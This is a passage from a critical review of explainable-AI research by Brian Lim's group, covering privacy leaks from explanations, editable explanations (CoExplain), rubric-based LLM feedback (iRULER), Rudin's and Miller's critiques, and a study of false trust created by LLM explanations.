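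Zhang and colleagues call a map faithful if it resembles the map for the clean image. In the sense used so far, though, the map that highlights the man may already be faithful. They themselves say that it represents what in the blurred photo is important to the network's prediction. If so, the map reveals a real weakness in the network, and replacing it with a better-looking one would hide that weakness. Their method is more defensible than merely replacing the map because it also retrains the network, and the better predictions suggest that the network has changed too. But the method assumes that the first network's maps were correct, and it needs a clean version of every training image.

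### Private data

Zhang and colleagues point out that privacy measures can damage explanations, since people sometimes blur photos to protect someone's identity. Explanations can also reveal private information, because they contain more information than the prediction alone, and some of it may concern the person whose data the AI processed. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, with Lim as senior author, showed in *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (2021) that saliency maps can help an outsider recover private images, including faces, that people had submitted to an AI system.

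The privacy risk grew when the system explained alternative outcomes as well as the one it predicted. This is awkward for Lim's programme, because the 2019 framework recommends such contrasts for people who ask "why this and not that?". Withholding explanations reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Zhao and colleagues called for a balance between explanation and privacy and left defences to future work.

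Other researchers have since found several kinds of leak. In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies and concluded that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. The risk depends on what the explanation reveals, who obtains it and what they already know. They also found that many studies changed both the attack method and the explanation, so it is hard to tell how much of the leak the explanation caused. Most of the evidence concerns tables and images, with little on text.

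Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating stored explanations as sensitive data, with limits on who can see them and how long an organisation keeps them. Common protections for training data are not enough, because an explanation may concern someone whose data was never used in training.

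## Can these explanations support trust and oversight, and do they answer the critics?

In 2020 university publicity for Lim's work from NUS Computing described a growing need for people to trust AI and presented XAI as a way to help them do so. In 2022 it added that people tend to trust XAI more as it becomes more human-centric, but gave no figures. Neither statement is a quotation from Lim. In 2020 he himself hoped for explanations that people are "comfortable and confident to use", which concerns the explanation more than the AI's answers. The 2019 framework had already recommended showing people when a prediction has low certainty so that they would discount it.

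On 4 May 2026, Lim sat on a panel at a workshop on trust in AI chatbots, held by the NUS Centre for Trusted Internet and Community. According to the centre's summary (NUS CTIC, 2026), a key theme of the discussion was that trust should be calibrated rather than treated as a goal in itself. The summary also includes a warning that warmth and apparent human-likeness can make people trust a chatbot too much. It doesn't attribute these points to individual panellists, so it isn't evidence of Lim's own view. The warning is relevant to his wish for AI "colleagues" who explain themselves relatably, because a relatable explanation could raise trust in a wrong answer as easily as in a right one.

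Asking people how much they trust a system won't reveal this problem. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with the AI's advice. Reliance is appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. In the 22 studies they reviewed, attempts to improve appropriate reliance, including explanations, had a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so they provide little evidence about professionals.

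### Letting users rewrite the rules

In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), with Lim as senior author, object that most explanations are one-way communication. A user who spots a mistake in such an explanation can ignore the AI's answer but can't correct the AI. They also warn that a reasonable-looking explanation can reinforce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook its errors. Their system, CoExplain, lets users edit the explanation and then changes the AI to match. They expect editing to improve users' understanding too, because people learn better from material they produce themselves (the generation effect).

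CoExplain works in three steps:

1. **Read.** The system trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network's predictions. The user sees the tree as a flowchart.
2. **Write.** The user changes the flowchart or draws a new one, and the system converts it into a neural network.
3. **Enhance.** The system trains that network on data, extracts a new tree from it, and shows the result beside the user's own. The user can accept all of the changes, some or none.

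The conversion in the second step is possible because simple arithmetic can express a tree's logic. Suppose a user writes that a house is expensive if it has at least 2,000 square feet and a build grade of at least 8. Each test gives 1 if the house passes and 0 if it fails. The network combines them with

both tests passed = max(0, first test + second test − 1)

which gives 1 if the house passes both and 0 otherwise. If several branches lead to the same answer, the network adds them up and caps the total at 1. To make training possible, it replaces each hard yes or no with a smooth curve, so it may depart slightly from the user's rule for houses close to a cut-off.

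In the third step, users can restrict the system to moving the cut-offs, say from 2,000 to 2,150 square feet, or let it reorganise the whole tree. Training then minimises

errors on the data + λ₁ × disagreement with the user's predictions + λ₂ × difference from the user's tree

The difference between the trees is the number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one into the other. Users decide how far the AI may depart from their rules by setting the two λ values with sliders.

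Chen and colleagues based this design on an elicitation study, in which 14 university students used a basic editor to write rules for predicting income, house prices and heart disease. Each student received a guideline rule as a starting point. Most preferred rules that followed their own logic, even though the guidelines were more accurate. One said that the more she focused on accuracy, "the less I used logic". The students did want help choosing cut-offs and reorganising rules they had already written.

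The main study compared 43 students in three groups. One group could only read the AI's tree, another edited rules by hand, and the third used CoExplain. The researchers split each dataset into two different populations, trained the AI on one, and derived the guideline rule from the other, so participants began with knowledge that conflicted with what the AI had learned. They then predicted the AI's output for 20 cases per dataset, first without the tree and then with it.

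| Result | Read only | Edited by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI's output with the tree: income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Predicted the AI's output with the tree: house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Predicted the AI's output with the tree: heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| AI's accuracy on its original population | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| AI's accuracy on the guideline population | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
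| Editing time | none | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

People who edited the rules were much better at predicting the AI than the read-only group. But they were predicting an AI they had just rewritten, while the read-only group faced an unfamiliar one. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." Some of the gain therefore came from users changing the AI to match their own thinking.

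The 14 students from the elicitation study appear to be the hand-editing group, since the paper labels both sets E1 to E14 and reports the first set's prediction results with the main study. If so, they took part before the researchers had designed CoExplain, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that participants were randomly assigned to the three groups.

For human oversight, the ability to correct the AI is an advance on a read-only display. When the AI had learned from the wrong population, it did no better than chance, while the edited versions were right in more than 70% of cases. However, the overall effect of explanation type on this measure was not statistically significant, and results varied a lot between datasets. Editing may also be quick. In a simulation on the heart data, retraining the network on labelled cases took 148 labels, or about 16 minutes' work, to match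 CoExplain.

The same power lets users make a good AI worse. On the AI's original population, hand-edited versions were 19 percentage points less accurate than the unedited one. CoExplain recovered about half of that loss, so the paper's description of its performance as "near-optimal" is generous. A loan officer who wrongly believes that older applicants are bad risks could write that belief into the bank's model, and the elicitation study suggests that she might keep it there even after seeing a lower accuracy score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the AI can reinforce incorrect reasoning when users lack knowledge of the subject.

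Users can also defer too much. Participants accepted 89.7% of CoExplain's suggested edits. Many had good reasons, such as not knowing a normal maximum heart rate, but one accepted a complete restructuring because "the AI will just give me a better one". The study didn't include deliberately bad suggestions, so its results can't distinguish sensible acceptance from automation bias. It also didn't test whether participants could catch the AI's errors, which is a different skill from predicting its output.

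### Setting the criteria for a language model

CoExplain handles a few named inputs and trees of at most 16 endpoints. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), which also has Lim as senior author, applies a similar idea to large language models that judge writing. Users write a rubric, a table that lists criteria such as organisation or vocabulary and describes several levels of quality for each. The model scores a text against the rubric, and users can then ask why it chose a level, why it didn't choose another, and how to reach a higher one. These questions come from Lim's early work on smart devices. The model also judges the user's rubric against a second rubric for what makes a good one.

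In an experiment with 48 students, essays improved by 30.8 points out of 100 when revised with iRULER, compared with 16.2 with ordinary written feedback from a language model. Essays revised using a rubric without the explanations improved by 23.8 points. iRULER's advantage over that rubric was not significant on this measure, but it was under a second scoring method. Participants who had used iRULER also improved more at revising without help. In a separate experiment, 36 people wrote rubrics from scratch, and those with iRULER wrote better ones.

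A language model did the scoring in both experiments, so iRULER may have taught people to get higher scores from the model without doing better work. Bai and colleagues checked this by having two experienced English tutors score 96 of the essays. The tutors' total scores agreed closely with the model's (weighted kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement on individual criteria was lower, ranging from 0.53 for content to 0.73 for language use.

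The evidence on control is weaker. According to the paper's introduction, users found iRULER more controllable, but neither experiment found a significant difference in their sense of control. Users choose the criteria and can read them, but can't see how the model applies them. iRULER produces its "why" explanations by prompting a language model to justify its score, and Bai and colleagues warn that such justifications can sound plausible without reflecting how the model reached that score.

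### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions such as those about bail or medical care need interpretable models rather than opaque models with explanations added afterwards. Her first premise is that interpretable models need not be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful, named measurements, she finds little difference in accuracy between simple and complex models. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors, yet a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. In Rudin's work predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, while interpretable results helped her team find faulty data and improve the predictions.

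CoExplain's test data are of this type, with four or five named inputs. The tree gave the same answer as the network in about 97% of cases. Chen and colleagues don't say so, but two models that agree on 97% of cases can differ in accuracy by at most three percentage points. A bank could therefore use the tree itself and lose little accuracy. Chen and colleagues use a neural network because it is accurate, trains flexibly and can take account of users' constraints. The last two are good reasons to have one while people edit the rules, but they don't explain why it should make the final decisions.

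Rudin's second premise is that a proxy can't be completely faithful, because one that always matched the original would make the original unnecessary. If it agrees 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. She concludes that people can't trust the explanations or the model behind them. That goes too far as a general rule, since people sensibly use medical tests with known error rates. But a CoExplain user wouldn't know which three explanations in a hundred were wrong. Software could reduce this problem by comparing the tree with the network on every case and flagging disagreements.

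Flagging wouldn't help with Rudin's next point, that a proxy can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A proxy could predict the same outcomes from race, wrongly suggesting that the model predicts someone's arrest because he is black. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it used a proxy to accuse COMPAS of depending on race. The 97% figure for CoExplain measures whether the answers match, so the reasons could still differ. Chen and colleagues found no clear link between faithfulness and the quality of people's edits, but faithfulness was high throughout their study.

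Rudin also objects that explanations often leave out too much. A saliency map for "Siberian husky" can look almost the same as one for "transverse flute", because it shows which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them. Lim's group shares this concern, so RexNet adds vocal cues and comparisons to its saliency maps.

Only some of the group's work follows Rudin's main recommendation. COGAM and DiagramNet build their explanations into the prediction. DiagramNet's gain in accuracy supports Rudin's view that using structure from the subject needn't reduce accuracy, although much of the model remains an opaque network. Incremental XAI, Comparables XAI and CoExplain still explain a separate model. Chen and colleagues cite Rudin when they suggest combining readable models with editing in high-stakes work, but they present this as an extension of their method, while Rudin would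 start with a readable model.

Her remedy settles whether the explanation is true, but it doesn't ensure that people will use it well. In the apartment-price experiments, people who were shown a fully readable model corrected its worst errors less.

### Miller's case for evidence without answers

Tim Miller, whose account of explanation Lim's group used in 2019, addresses that gap in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He starts from evidence that many people don't engage with explanations. In some experiments he cites, explanations failed to reduce over-reliance on wrong recommendations, and sometimes increased it. He attributes this partly to the recommendation itself, which fixes people's attention on one option and takes control away from them. An explanation then justifies that option and gives little help to someone who doubts it.

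Miller contrasts this with how good decision-makers work. In a study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best jumped to a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. Miller therefore proposes "evaluative AI", in which the user picks a hypothesis and the system supplies evidence for and against it. For a skin lesion, the system might narrow seven conditions to three without ranking them. A doctor who suspects basal cell carcinoma would learn that the lesion's location and colour support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry and recent colour change count against it.

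For a related reason, he rejects Rudin's solution, a readable model, as decision support. Such a model shows how it reached its recommendation, but the user still has to work out the alternatives and compare them.

Lim's group had reached part of this position by 2019, when it advised showing findings before diagnoses, and most of the clinicians who tried its prototype worked in that order. The later systems follow Miller's proposal less closely, though neither he nor Lim's group makes these comparisons. In DiagramNet, the machine tests a hypothesis for each heart disease and the doctor sees the shape that fits best. Showing how well the other shapes fit, and where each one fails, would be closer to what Miller wants. CoExplain lets users take the initiative by stating their own rules first, but it still gives them a recommendation when it replies with a rewritten tree and an accuracy score.

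Miller acknowledges that his proposal has weak points. People who ignore recommendations may also ignore evidence, and weighing several options takes more effort than accepting one. He recommends the approach for important decisions that are rare enough to allow time for thought, so it would suit a difficult diagnosis better than thousands of routine loan applications.

### Testing explanations against wrong answers

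An experiment with language models partly tests both critics' claims. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight problems and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The AI had answered half of the problems wrongly. The researchers put 25 people in each of five groups, which differed in what they saw alongside the answer. A reasoning trace is the text a model generates before it answers.

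| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |

One-sided arguments made people more willing to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Two-sided arguments helped them accept more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones, as Miller would hope. But the experiment didn't test his full proposal, because everyone saw the AI's answer first and nobody chose which hypotheses to examine.

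The differences are also small for a study of this size. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the gap between two-sided arguments and no explanation is roughly seven judgements, which could easily be chance. The main text reports no significance tests for these comparisons. Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Their table contradicts this, since false trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation.

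Another result supports Rudin's concern about faithfulness. A different model wrote the one-sided arguments after the fact, so they couldn't show how the first model had reached its answer. Participants still rated them as helpful for understanding how it had done so in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning traces. Her remedy is harder to apply here, since nobody has a short list of rules that can solve advanced physics problems. For high-stakes uses of such models, her argument suggests either doing without them or using them to help build a readable model that makes the decisions.

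The result is also a warning for Lim's approach, although the experiment didn't include any of his group's methods. People can find an explanation relatable and helpful when it has no connection to the AI's reasoning. In the rubric-writing experiment, participants with iRULER rated its feedback as more correct (2.2 on a scale from −3 to 3) than those who saw a rubric and scores without explanations (1.1), even though the same method produced the scores in both groups. The explanations may have helped people see that the scores were sound, or merely persuaded them to accept the scores. To find out, Bai and colleagues would have to include some wrong scores and see whether people with explanations reject them more often than people without.
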